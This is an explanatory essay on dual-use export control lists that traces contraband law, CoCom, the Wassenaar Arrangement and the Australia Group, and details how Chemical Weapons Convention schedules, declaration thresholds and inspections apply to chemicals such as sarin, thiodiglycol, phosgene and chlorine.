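# Dual-use control lists: how the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement separate controlled items from open trade

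## What a control list is and where the three systems came from

A dual-use item is a good, material, organism, piece of software or body of know-how with both civilian and weapons uses. Most trade in such items is harmless, so governments seldom ban it outright. Instead, they draw up a control list, an agreed list of items that people may export, make or hold only with permission, or only if they declare them. Unlisted items can normally be traded freely. The main exception is a catch-all control, which lets a government require permission for an unlisted item when the exporter knows, or is told, that it may be used in a weapons programme. Permission to export comes as a licence, which a government grants for a particular sale after checking the item, the buyer and the stated use. Because a buyer refused in one country can try another, exporting states have formed export control regimes,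 informal groups whose members agree on common lists and apply them through their own laws.

Two of these regimes are the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and civilian technology that can be used to make them. The Chemical Weapons Convention also relies partly on lists, but it is a treaty and regulates more than trade.

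A thermal camera shows how a list works in practice. A surveyor uses one to find where a house leaks heat, a fire crew to see through smoke, and a soldier to see at night. The relevant entry on the European Union's dual-use list covers cameras with a certain detector, a two-dimensional array of tiny heat-sensitive elements that respond to wavelengths between 8,000 and 14,000 nanometres. It does not use the words "infrared cameras", as Evans (2014) points out in *Revising export control lists*. When a company wants to sell a thermal camera abroad, it and the export control officials first have to work out whether the camera fits the entry's description. If it does, the company applies for a licence, and a licensing officer decides whether this buyer should have the camera. At the border, a customs officer checks the camera against the licence.

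Evans emphasizes the gap between the goods being shipped and the text on the list. At every step someone has to decide whether the goods match the text, and people in different offices may decide differently. A broad entry is easy to match but covers a great deal of harmless trade. A narrow entry spares that trade, but it goes out of date sooner and gives companies more room to argue that their product falls outside it. A very exact entry can come close to a blueprint for the item.

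### Contraband and the lists of 1909

The idea of dual-use goods goes back at least to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who proposed a rule for which cargoes a navy at war may seize. His *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625) sorted all goods into three classes: those useful only in war, those of no use in war, and those useful in both war and peace. A navy could seize the purely military goods, had to let the harmless ones pass, and could seize the ambiguous ones depending on the state of the war. Lawyers later called the military goods absolute contraband and the ambiguous goods conditional contraband.

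The *Declaration concerning the Laws of Naval War* (1909), usually known as the Declaration of London, turned the three classes into three lists. The eleven entries for absolute contraband covered arms, ammunition, armour plate, warships and pack animals suitable for war. The fourteen entries for conditional contraband included food, fuel, railway stock, barbed wire and field glasses. Another seventeen entries listed goods that no state could declare contraband, including raw cotton, rubber, metallic ores, soap and household furniture. A navy could seize absolute contraband on its way to enemy territory, but conditional contraband only if it was going to the enemy's armed forces or a government department. The Spectator (1909) called it "an infinite boon for shippers" to know what was contraband and what was not.

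The weak point was that a state could add to the lists by notifying other governments, without their agreement. It could add articles used exclusively for war to the absolute list and articles with both military and civilian uses to the conditional list. Evans describes this as a freedom to move items from less restrictive lists to more restrictive ones. This is slightly broader than the Declaration's text, which gave no right to change the free list. Ten states signed the Declaration but none ratified it, according to Fandom's *London Declaration concerning the Laws of Naval War*, a wiki article, so it never bound anyone.

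Britain's first contraband list of the First World War, printed in The London Gazette (1914) on 5 August, nonetheless followed the 1909 Declaration's absolute entries almost word for word. According to a British statement of policy in *Nelson's History of the War*, Orders in Council of August and October 1914 adopted the Declaration's rules, with modifications, but rejected its lists. Royal proclamations added articles in September and replaced the lists in October and again in December. The December text, *Revising the List of Articles to Be Treated as Contraband of War* (1914), counted glycerine, acetone and sulphur as absolute contraband because they were ingredients of explosives. Another wartime list, in The Gazette, named soap, bones and many metallic ores, all of which the Declaration had placed on the free list.

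By February 1915 the British Foreign Office saw no practical value in having two classes of contraband. In a passage quoted in Garner's *Prize Law during the World War*, it explained that so many Germans were taking part in the war, directly or indirectly, that it was no longer possible to tell the armed forces from the civilian population, and that the German government had taken control of practically everything on the conditional list. A month later, according to the statement in *Nelson's History of the War*, the Allies decided to stop all goods they could prove were going to or coming from Germany. In April 1916 Britain issued a single alphabetical list of several hundred articles, and Garner notes that other governments followed. Courts that ruled on captured ships never completely abandoned the old distinction, and a British judge was still applying it to cattle fodder in 1918. For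 merchants, however, the free list was gone, and Evans concludes that essentially all trade had become contraband.

Britain's separate bans on its own merchants' trade with the enemy took a similar course, as officials judged which goods were dangerous by the kind of war they expected to fight. *Trade in War*, a Cornell University Press study, traces the bans product by product. At first, when ministers expected a short war, British law still allowed trade with the enemy in machine guns and trench-digging tools, because nobody thought they would matter before the war ended. As the war lengthened, the bans spread to raw materials, and then to goods from which a determined enemy might recover raw materials, such as tinplate bakery utensils.

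The collapse offers only limited lessons because the Declaration was never in force and the belligerents were fighting a total war, but two of its causes could also operate in peacetime. Each belligerent could lengthen its lists alone, and the neutral states that wanted shorter ones had no vote. The conditional list also relied on telling military customers from civilian ones, which became hopeless once the whole German economy served the war.

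### From CoCom to Wassenaar

Contraband law applied only in wartime, and navies enforced it by seizing cargoes at sea. The League of Nations tried to supervise the arms trade through conventions in 1919 and 1925, but too few states ratified them. According to Evans, states still kept up the practice of controlling their own exports in peacetime as well as in war.

In 1950, early in the Cold War, the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy, Belgium and Norway set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep military and advanced civilian technology from communist states. It kept three lists (atomic, munitions and industrial) and never published them. A French company that wanted to sell a listed computer to China needed CoCom's approval as well as the French government's. No later regime has had the power to block a member's exports in this way.

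CoCom's members argued most over what belonged on the lists. Evans uses the political scientist Michael Mastanduno's distinction between economic warfare and a strategic embargo. Under economic warfare, which the United States favoured in CoCom's first years and again in the early 1980s, a list should cover anything that strengthens an adversary's economy, because military power rests on economic power. European members preferred a strategic embargo, limited to technology that makes a direct and significant contribution to military capability. This narrower approach often produced longer entries, because they had to specify the controlled items more exactly. The dispute was again about the extent of Grotius's ambiguous class, but now an ally could resist its expansion.

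CoCom lost much of its purpose when the Berlin Wall fell. Its members, by then seventeen, dissolved it on 31 March 1994 at a meeting in Wassenaar, a Dutch town near The Hague, and opened talks on a successor. The talks soon included Russia and several former Warsaw Pact states. Because former adversaries were now taking part, the negotiators had to redefine the threat they were guarding against. They dropped an early idea of a North-South division and settled on the danger that a state might build up enough arms and technology to destabilize its region. They agreed on the new body in December 1995, and its founding document followed in July 1996.

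The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by NTI, a non-profit group focused on weapons of mass destruction. Membership is voluntary, and the Arrangement is not based on a treaty. It does not name any state as a target and cannot approve or refuse a sale. Members agree on the control lists by consensus, but each makes its own licensing decisions. They report some of their transfers and refusals to one another.

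### The two chemical systems

The Australia Group began after a United Nations investigation found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. It also emerged that Iraq had obtained many of the materials through legitimate trade, some of it with Western suppliers. In April 1984 several countries began to require licences for certain chemicals. *20 Years of Australia Group Cooperation* (2005), from the National Agency for Export Controls, reports that these countries' rules differed and that buyers tried to exploit the differences. Australia proposed that the countries harmonise their lists, and fifteen of them met in Brussels in June 1985.

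The group later extended its controls to biological weapons and to the equipment for making chemical or biological weapons. It now has 42 states and the European Union as participants (Brockmann, 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*), and it is the only multilateral export control regime without Russia. Its commitments are not legally binding. Members control transfers of listed items, including precursors, the chemicals used to make weapons agents. The group does not cover items that a factory makes and keeps in its own country.

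The Chemical Weapons Convention covers the production of chemicals as well as trade in them. States began signing it in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997. Members may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and they must make sure that nobody under their jurisdiction does so either. Three schedules annexed to the treaty list toxic chemicals and precursors that are subject to declaration, inspection and limits on trade. The prohibition can also cover chemicals outside the schedules, because it depends on the purpose for which someone holds a chemical.

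| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Australia Group | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding treaty | Informal; members apply the lists through national law | Informal; members apply the lists through national law |
| Membership | 193 states | 42 states and the European Union | 42 states |
| What is listed | Toxic chemicals and precursors, in three schedules | Precursors, pathogens, toxins, production equipment, related software and technology | Conventional arms; dual-use goods, software and technology |
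| What is controlled | Development, production, possession, transfer and use | Transfer only | Transfer only |
| Decision rule | Consensus if possible; otherwise a two-thirds vote on matters of substance | Consensus | Consensus |

The Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement decide by consensus, so any one member can block the addition of a new item or the removal of an obsolete one. Under the Declaration of London, by contrast, a single government could add items to its own list by sending a letter.

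### Partitioned governance and five tests

Some recent writers on dangerous technology have proposed something similar to the old three-way division, but with a different principle for drawing the line. Under partitioned governance, a central authority would strictly control a few technologies too dangerous to leave open and leave the rest free. The candidates for control are offence-dominant technologies, which make attacking cheaper or easier than defending. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum essay, gives a common reason for expecting such technologies: defenders have many weak points to secure, and an attacker needs only one. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines biological tools that would let anybody with basic training kill millions. Deterrence might work among a handful of states with such tools, but it is much less likely to work among thousands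 of individuals. Nobody can recall a technology once it has spread, so on this view the authority has to act before then. Where defence has the advantage, this reason for control doesn't apply, and people can keep the benefits of open trade and research. However, tight control of the worst technologies, mainly nuclear weapons, has been feasible partly because there are few of them, and it may not stay feasible if there are many.

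None of the three systems chooses its entries by whether they favour attack over defence, and Wassenaar is the furthest from doing so. It aims to prevent destabilising accumulations, which depend on how much a state acquires and where. A thermal camera, for example, helps a defender as much as an attacker. When members choose dual-use items, they consider, among other things, whether buyers can get the item elsewhere and whether it can be clearly specified. Wassenaar's record is therefore good evidence on whether governments can run a long technical list, but not on whether they can recognise technologies that favour attack. The chemical systems come closer to choosing items on that basis, since they single out one class of weapon for exceptional treatment.

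At least five things would have to be true for partition by list to work. Evans identifies the first three as assumptions of any export control system, and the other two follow from the proposal.

1. Officials can define the items. The definition has to be clear to the exporters and customs officers who use it, narrow enough to leave out harmless goods, and vague enough not to instruct a weapon-maker. A new organism, for instance, may turn out to cause disease only after its makers have distributed it, and until then no list entry based on known dangers will describe it.

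2. Officials can identify the dangerous recipients. This means knowing who will really use the item, and also guessing who will still be friendly in twenty years, since an exporter cannot take back a completed transfer. Export controls do nothing about a dangerous user who lives in the exporting country.

3. Governments can control the transfers. They have little hope of this when many outside suppliers sell the same thing. Wide availability does not always make listing pointless, however. The Australia Group lists one bacterium that it acknowledges to be ubiquitous, because past weapons programmes acquired it, and a deliberate purchase may still be worth noticing.

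4. Governments can move the line in time. Evans treats this partly as a matter of definition, since an entry has to stay accurate for at least as long as the next revision takes. It deserves a test of its own because a perfectly good definition can arrive after the technology has spread. In the Wassenaar process, a proposal takes at least a year to reach national law, and often much longer.

5. What lies outside the line stays open. The Declaration's free list failed this test within months of the outbreak of war. In peacetime the pressure is milder, but developing countries complained during the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention that Australia Group controls would get in the way of normal trade in chemicals, and the treaty's Article XI promises that its members will avoid hampering economic and technological development. The National Agency for Export Controls reports a minimal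 effect on total trade, though that is the participants' own account of their work.

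## How the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals by purpose, so whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends on its intended use, not on whether it appears on one of the three schedules. Chlorine is on none of them, but it becomes a chemical weapon when an air force drops it on a town. A defence laboratory can lawfully keep a few grams of the nerve agent sarin to test gas masks, even though sarin is on the strictest schedule.

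### A ban based on purpose

Article II of the treaty defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals and their precursors, except those intended for a permitted purpose, as long as the types and quantities fit that purpose. This rule is known as the general purpose criterion.

Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical, whatever its origin, whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. A precursor is any chemical that reacts at any stage in the production of a toxic one. Read literally, these definitions cover a large part of what the chemical industry makes, and nearly all of it is lawful only because of the exception for permitted purposes. These purposes fall into four groups: peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such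 as rocket fuel; and law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The two conditions in the exception complement each other. Intention is what matters in principle, but inspectors cannot see it. They can see the types and quantities of chemicals, which can reveal the intention. A water company has an obvious use for several tonnes of chlorine, but an infantry battalion does not. A laboratory working on antidotes may need a few grams of nerve agent, but it would struggle to explain a tonne.

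Because the criterion names no chemicals, it already covers poisons that nobody has made yet, including any that a computer program might design. But it gives factory owners and customs officers very little guidance, and no inspectorate could visit every place that holds something toxic. The schedules make the criterion workable. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, which contains them, states that they identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

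### How a chemical gets its schedule

The Annex gives criteria for each schedule. States must take these into account, but a chemical does not have to meet all of them.

Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no permitted use that states have developed, produced, stockpiled or used as weapons. It also covers chemicals that pose a high risk because they are close in structure to a Schedule 1 chemical and probably behave like it, are toxic enough to serve as weapons, or are precursors one step away from a Schedule 1 agent. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk, either as poisons or as important precursors, and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that have a history as weapons or pose some other risk, and that industry may make in large quantities.

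The schedules sort chemicals by commercial importance as well as by danger. Phosgene, a gas that killed many soldiers in the First World War, is on Schedule 3 because plastics makers now need so much of it. Where a proven weapon is also a major industrial product, the Convention imposes lighter duties instead of strict control.

Some entries name a single chemical and others a whole family. When an entry gives a range of alkyl groups (small carbon-and-hydrogen attachments to a molecule), every possible combination counts as listed unless the Annex expressly exempts it. Such an entry can cover many chemicals, including some that no one has ever made. But because the entry defines the family by its structure, a molecule with a slightly different structure can fall outside it.

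The duties attached to each schedule are in the treaty's Verification Annex, which the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* prints in full.

| | When a site must declare | When it is open to routine inspection | Exports to states outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any production, except in laboratories making less than 100 g a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | All declared facilities | Banned |
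| Schedule 2 | Production, processing or consumption above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | Banned |
| Schedule 3 | Production above 30 tonnes | Production above 200 tonnes | Allowed with an end-use certificate |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Production above 200 tonnes in total, or above 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Above 200 tonnes | No specific rule |

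What these rules mean in practice depends on what a factory makes.

### A nerve agent

No company can make sarin, a Schedule 1 chemical, for an ordinary market. The Convention allows Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes, a narrower range than Article II lists. A country may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined, and may acquire no more than one tonne in any year.

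The state must normally concentrate production in one small-scale facility that it has approved. No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 litres, the larger vessels together may not exceed 500 litres, and the production lines may not run continuously. These limits make it hard to turn a lawful laboratory into a weapons plant without rebuilding it. The state describes a new facility to the OPCW at least 180 days before work starts, then reports each year on past and planned production. Inspectors visit the facility and can leave monitoring instruments there. The OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025) lists 24 states with declared Schedule 1 facilities, 21 of which reported their plans for 2026 by that October's deadline.

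The convention makes exceptions for smaller amounts. One further facility may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes, and others may each make up to 10 kg a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. A research or medical laboratory that makes less than 100 g a year does not have to submit a declaration to the OPCW or undergo inspection.

National law can fill part of this gap. In Britain, anyone who makes, holds or uses a Schedule 1 chemical needs a licence, with limited exemptions. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), eleven organisations received licences in 2025, two of them for production. The country has one declared Schedule 1 facility, at the Porton Down defence laboratory.

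The sending and receiving states must both notify the OPCW at least 30 days before transferring a Schedule 1 chemical, and the receiving state may not pass it on to a third. The 30-day requirement caused problems for transfers of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison used in medical diagnosis. Since 1999, the treaty has let states transfer up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes if they notify the OPCW by the time of the transfer.

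### A precursor with civilian uses

Thiodiglycol is a solvent found in some inks and dyes. It is also a precursor of mustard gas, so the treaty lists it in part B of Schedule 2, which covers precursors. An ink factory that uses six tonnes a year must declare the site because it is over the one-tonne threshold, but it will not receive a routine inspection unless its use passes ten tonnes. Part A has lower thresholds because it covers toxic chemicals rather than precursors. The declaration threshold is 100 kg for most of these chemicals and 1 kg for BZ, an incapacitating agent marked with an asterisk in the schedule.

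The factory must declare if it went over the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years or expects to do so in the next one. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires the declaration to give the site's exact location, its main activities and production capacity, how much of the chemical it made, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and for what purposes. If the owner later plans extra work with the chemical, the state must declare it at least five days before the work begins.

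A site over the inspection threshold gets a first visit within a year of its first declaration. After that, inspectors can return up to twice a year, giving at least 48 hours' notice and staying for up to 96 hours. They compare the factory's records with its declaration and take samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals. They also confirm that the site is making no Schedule 1 agent and that nobody has diverted the precursor to a forbidden use.

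The treaty generally exempts mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 chemical, unless the amount and the ease of recovering it create a risk. It leaves the concentration limit to guidelines. India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention applies 30 per cent for part B chemicals and 1 per cent for part A, so ink with a small share of thiodiglycol, a part B chemical, would be exempt. The same approach applies to Schedule 3 and keeps ordinary consumer goods out of the system.

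The factory may not sell thiodiglycol to a buyer in a state outside the treaty. Only four states were outside it in September 2025: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. The ban therefore affects little trade, though it gives those four a reason to join.

### Phosgene

The rules are lighter for the seventeen Schedule 3 chemicals, which include phosgene, used to make polyurethane foam. According to the UK government's guidance in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a site must declare each year if it made more than 30 tonnes of any of these chemicals, and the OPCW can inspect it from 200 tonnes. Only production counts, so a plant that buys phosgene and uses it up does not have to declare its site, however much it buys.

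The company does not report an exact figure either, only a range such as 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes. This protects commercial secrets, but an inspector who knows output only within a factor of ten cannot tell whether a truckload is missing. Inspectors mainly check that the plant is not producing Schedule 1 agents. They give at least 120 hours' notice, stay for no more than 24 hours, and see the records only if the inspected state agrees that this would help.

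Phosgene can legally be exported to a state outside the treaty if that state's government certifies the quantity, end use and end user, and promises that the phosgene will be used only for permitted purposes and not transferred again. The treaty required its members to consider stronger measures five years after it entered into force.

Governments also collect figures on imports and exports for national totals. Britain sets no minimum quantity for these reports, and many organisations besides the large producers file them, with 253 contributing in 2025. The UK government tells companies that filing such a report does not by itself expose them to inspection.

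### Chlorine

Chlorine meets two of the criteria for Schedule 3 but is not on it. It was the first gas used on a large scale in the First World War, and it is produced commercially in huge quantities. It is a basic industrial chemical, and water companies use it as a disinfectant.

The treaty also requires plants that make large amounts of unscheduled organic chemicals to declare themselves, unless they make only explosives or hydrocarbons. According to the US *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, the purpose is to identify facilities capable of producing chemical warfare agents or their precursors. The threshold is lower for products containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. These elements occur in nerve agents and mustard gas, so a plant that routinely handles them already has some of the relevant experience and equipment.

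This rule does not cover chlorine either, because it applies only to organic chemicals, which are compounds of carbon, and chlorine contains no carbon. The owner of a chlorine plant must follow national safety law, but the Convention requires no declaration, routine inspection or certificate for sales abroad, whatever the plant's size. It requires only that the owner not make, keep or sell the gas for use as a weapon.

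One argument for leaving chlorine off the schedules is that controls would burden an enormous and mostly harmless trade. Inspectors would also probably learn little. They can discover that a factory has processed a Schedule 2 precursor further than it declared, but chlorine needs no further processing to be used as a weapon, so a lawful plant and an unlawful buyer have the same gas.

### What inspectors get to see

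By the end of 2024, 88 states had declared facilities or activities for 2023, 68 of them on time (OPCW, 2025). The OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 states by the end of August 2025, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference. The usual plan was 241 industry inspections a year, but the number fell during the pandemic. The plan for both 2024 and 2025 was 200 a year, including 130 at plants making unscheduled organic chemicals. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the conference of states parties* welcomed an agreement to return to 241 in 2027.

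The treaty also limits how often inspectors can visit any one country. For Schedule 3 plants and plants making unscheduled organic chemicals, the yearly maximum is three plus 5 per cent of the declared sites, or 20 if that is lower. A country reaches the ceiling of 20 at 340 sites. India declared 613 such sites in 2019, so inspectors could visit at most about one in 30 of them in a year. The chance is somewhat higher for the larger plants because some of the others are below the inspection threshold.

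Britain's figures suggest that inspectors concentrate on the more sensitive chemicals. Between 1997 and 2025, British organisations filed 348 annual declarations for Schedule 2 chemicals and received 48 inspections, or about one for every seven declarations. For unscheduled organic chemicals, they filed some 3,100 declarations and received 93 inspections, or about one for every 33. Britain had five inspections in 2025, three of them at plants in the unscheduled group, and the department reports that none left an unresolved issue.

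A clean inspection result is limited evidence that a country is complying with the convention. According to UK government guidance (2016), the aim of an inspection is essentially to check that a site's declaration is accurate and its activities are consistent with it. The government also hopes that inspections will deter violations, and they do make it riskier to hide weapons production inside a known factory. But a secret factory has no declaration to check, and it will never be chosen in the random selection that decides which plants inspectors visit.

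### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, during its civil war. An international mission removed and destroyed more than 1,300 tons of declared chemicals, and in January 2016 the OPCW confirmed the destruction of everything Syria had declared. The OPCW could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and it later concluded that the government had been trying to mislead it about a secret programme.

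Attacks, many of them with chlorine, continued after Syria joined the convention. In the best-known case, at Douma in April 2018, OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on residential buildings, killing 43 people. Syria and its ally Russia rejected the finding. According to an OPCW note on terrorism (2026), four investigation reports issued between 2020 and January 2026 name the Syrian armed forces as perpetrators, and another names the Islamic State group.

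The general purpose criterion made Syria's use of chlorine illegal even though chlorine is not a scheduled chemical, because dropping it on people is not a permitted purpose. Had the treaty banned only scheduled chemicals, Syria could have given up its nerve agents and claimed full compliance while it gassed towns with chlorine.

The schedules, by contrast, gave no warning of Syria's chlorine attacks. Syria could import chlorine or make it at home without telling the OPCW, and it had real civilian needs for it. Even if chlorine had been on Schedule 3, declaring the tonnage would not have shown that the air force was taking some. The treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, years after the first attacks. Rebels ended the old government's programme when they overthrew President Assad in December 2024, and the members have since restored Syria's rights under a new government.

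### Tear gas and chloropicrin in Ukraine

The legal status of tear gas depends on its use. Tear gas is a riot control agent, which Article II defines as an unscheduled chemical that quickly causes irritation or disabling effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. Police may use it against a riot, but Article I prohibits soldiers from using it as a method of warfare.

Ukraine published a national report on the subject in 2026. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* says the report concluded that Russia is using riot control agents on the battlefield, and that OPCW staff confirmed the report's methods met their own standards. This confirmation strongly supports the methods, but it is not an OPCW finding about who was responsible, which Britain has called for the organisation to make. Russia denies using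 chemical weapons and has accused Ukraine of using them.

Farmers use chloropicrin to fumigate soil, and armies used it as a gas in the First World War. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using it against Ukrainian troops, which Russia denied. Unlike tear gas, chloropicrin is on Schedule 3, so it cannot be a riot control agent under Article II, even though it irritates the eyes. An army that used it therefore could not claim the exception for law enforcement.

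Its place on the schedule does little to prevent such use. A company that makes more than 30 tonnes a year must declare its plant, but it reports only a rough range for output. The reporting rules for tear gas require even less detail. Each state tells the OPCW which riot control agents it holds, but not how much of each, and inspectors do not count the grenades. The system does not track either type of chemical from production to battlefield use.

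### Navalny and epibatidine

Epibatidine is a poison first found in the skin of a South American frog, and researchers have studied it as a painkiller. In 2026 the British government said it had probably killed Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* said Russia "highly likely used" the toxin to poison him. The later statement to the treaty's annual conference repeated the judgement.

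Neither statement gives the evidence. Both are worded more cautiously about Navalny's death than about his 2020 poisoning, which they describe as an established fact. Russia denies killing him, and Russian officials have attributed his death to natural causes.

Epibatidine is not on any schedule. The only natural toxins on Schedule 1 are saxitoxin and ricin. If the British account is right, the killing was still a use of a chemical weapon, because epibatidine can kill, and murder is not a permitted purpose. But no laboratory would have had to declare it. The reporting rules for unscheduled organic chemicals cover epibatidine in principle, but they require reports only from plants that make tonnes of such chemicals.

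Adding epibatidine to Schedule 1 would do little to change this. A research laboratory could still make up to 100 g a year without a declaration, far more than a poisoner needs. Listing the Novichok nerve agents had a similar limit. According to the British government, Russian operatives used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The treaty's members responded in 2019 by adding several Novichoks to Schedule 1, with effect from June 2020. Two months after that, Navalny fell ill in Siberia, and the OPCW found that the agent in his body resembled the new entries but was not on the schedule. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks.

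More sensitive detection may deal with such small quantities better than a longer list would. Laboratories cannot prevent a poisoning, but they can make it harder to pass off as a natural death. Britain has supported a network of laboratories that can identify biological toxins, and the OPCW's Executive Council has agreed to strengthen the organisation's capacity for this kind of analysis.

### When a state is willing to cheat

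Under the Convention, any member that suspects another of cheating outside its declared sites can request a short-notice challenge inspection anywhere in that state's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. OPCW staff practise for such inspections, but as of the organisation's 2025 paper no state had requested one, even in Syria.

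A challenge inspection might find a hidden factory, but it would be much less useful against a few grams of toxin or a crate of tear gas grenades, which a government can move or use up before inspectors arrive. If inspectors prove a violation, the OPCW has no force of its own to stop it. Its members can suspend a state's rights or refer the case to the United Nations Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

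## How the Australia Group and Wassenaar lists work in trade

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention check what factories do with chemicals. The Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement apply earlier, when someone abroad orders a chemical, a machine or a set of plans. Officials in the exporting country decide whether to approve the order, using lists and rules their government has agreed with the other members.

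### What the lists contain

The Australia Group keeps five lists: precursors, equipment for making chemicals, equipment for biological work, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. Chemicals and organisms have names, so their entries can be short. The Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025) names 91 precursors, each with a registry number that a customs officer can look up. The Convention often covers a whole family of related chemicals in one entry, but the group tends to list each chemical separately. Seventeen consecutive entries on its list are for closely related chemicals that differ only in the small groups of atoms attached to them. Under a technical note, the control applies to any chemical with the same structural formula, whatever its name or number. The Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) also identifies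 most items by name, though one entry covers every member of the Ebolavirus genus.

Machines have no standard names as chemicals do, so the equipment entries define them by properties such as volume, flow rate and the metal of an inner wall. The list of chemical equipment includes some items that protect people, such as incinerators for destroying weapons agents and monitors that detect very low concentrations of them. A civil defence agency can use such a monitor, but a weapons plant can also use one to protect its workers.

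The Wassenaar Arrangement has two lists. Its munitions list has 22 entries for weapons and other military goods, from rifles to warships, along with related software and know-how. Its dual-use list has nine categories. The first five cover special materials, the processing of materials, electronics, computers, and telecommunications together with information security. The other four cover sensors and lasers, navigation and avionics, marine equipment, and aircraft, spacecraft and their engines. Many of the entries use a performance threshold to determine whether an item is controlled.

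Letters divide each category by type of item. A covers equipment and components, B the machines that make or test them, C materials, D software and E technology, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Without controls on B through E, a buyer who could not import a laser might import the machine that makes it, or the drawings.

Wassenaar also marks some dual-use items as Sensitive, and a smaller group of these as Very Sensitive. The marks mainly affect what governments tell one another about sales to countries outside the Arrangement. For ordinary dual-use items, members report licence refusals only in aggregate, twice a year. For Sensitive items, they report each refusal within 60 days, and preferably within 30, and also report totals of the licences they have granted twice a year. Members have promised to treat Very Sensitive items with extreme vigilance, but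 each government decides what that requires.

The European Union merges the Australia Group and Wassenaar lists with those of the nuclear and missile regimes. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the combined list has more than 1,800 items. It keeps Wassenaar's nine categories, adds one for nuclear goods and gives each entry a code. Thermal cameras are listed under 6A003, where 6 stands for sensors and lasers and A for equipment. Chemical reaction vessels are listed under 2B350, where 2 stands for materials processing, B for production equipment, and a number in the 300s for an entry that came from the Australia Group.

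### A reaction vessel, line by line

A reaction vessel is a tank in which chemicals react, usually a cylinder with a stirrer, ports for pipes and a jacket for heating or cooling fluid. Manufacturers of medicines and fine chemicals use these vessels every day, and a nerve agent plant would need them too. They are the first entry in the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (12 March 2026). The entry covers a vessel if its total internal volume is more than 100 litres and less than 20,000 litres and every surface that touches the chemicals is made of certain materials.

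The lower limit excludes laboratory glassware and the small vessels used to test a process, while the upper limit excludes the biggest tanks in the bulk chemical industry. The list gives no reason for either figure. The lower one matches the Convention's 100-litre ceiling for a reaction vessel in a state's small-scale facility for Schedule 1 chemicals. Controlling vessels above the upper limit would probably catch mostly harmless trade, because a weapons programme needs far less output than a producer of industrial chemicals. Both limits refer to geometric volume, which is the full capacity of the empty shell, regardless of how far the operator intends to fill it.

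The materials all resist corrosion. Making weapons agents and their precursors often involves chemicals that would corrode ordinary steel, but many civilian processes involve such chemicals too. The US Government's *Australia Group Common Control List Handbook* (2024), an unofficial guide for licensing and customs officers, gives typical uses for each material.

| Material touching the chemicals | Threshold in the entry | Typical civilian uses |
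|---|---|---|
| Nickel and its alloys | More than 40% nickel | Handling acids, chlorine compounds and sea water |
| Nickel-chromium alloys | More than 25% nickel and 20% chromium | Handling acids, chlorine compounds and sea water |
| Fluoropolymers (plastics such as Teflon) | More than 35% fluorine | Semiconductors, medicines, food |
| Glass or a glass lining | None | Medicines, fine chemicals |
| Tantalum and its alloys | Tantalum is the largest ingredient | Handling strong acids and bromine; medicines |
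| Titanium and its alloys | Titanium is the largest ingredient | Power plants, oil refineries, desalination |
| Zirconium and its alloys | Zirconium is the largest ingredient | Chemical processing, especially with acids |
| Niobium and its alloys | Niobium is the largest ingredient | Nitric acid production |

The nickel and chromium thresholds keep most everyday equipment off the list. The stainless steel in a brewery or a dairy contains much less nickel than the entry requires. A trade name alone does not show whether an alloy is covered, because manufacturers sell several alloys under one name and only some of them may qualify. Some standard grades allow chromium content both above and below 20 per cent, so the exporter may need the composition of the particular metal.

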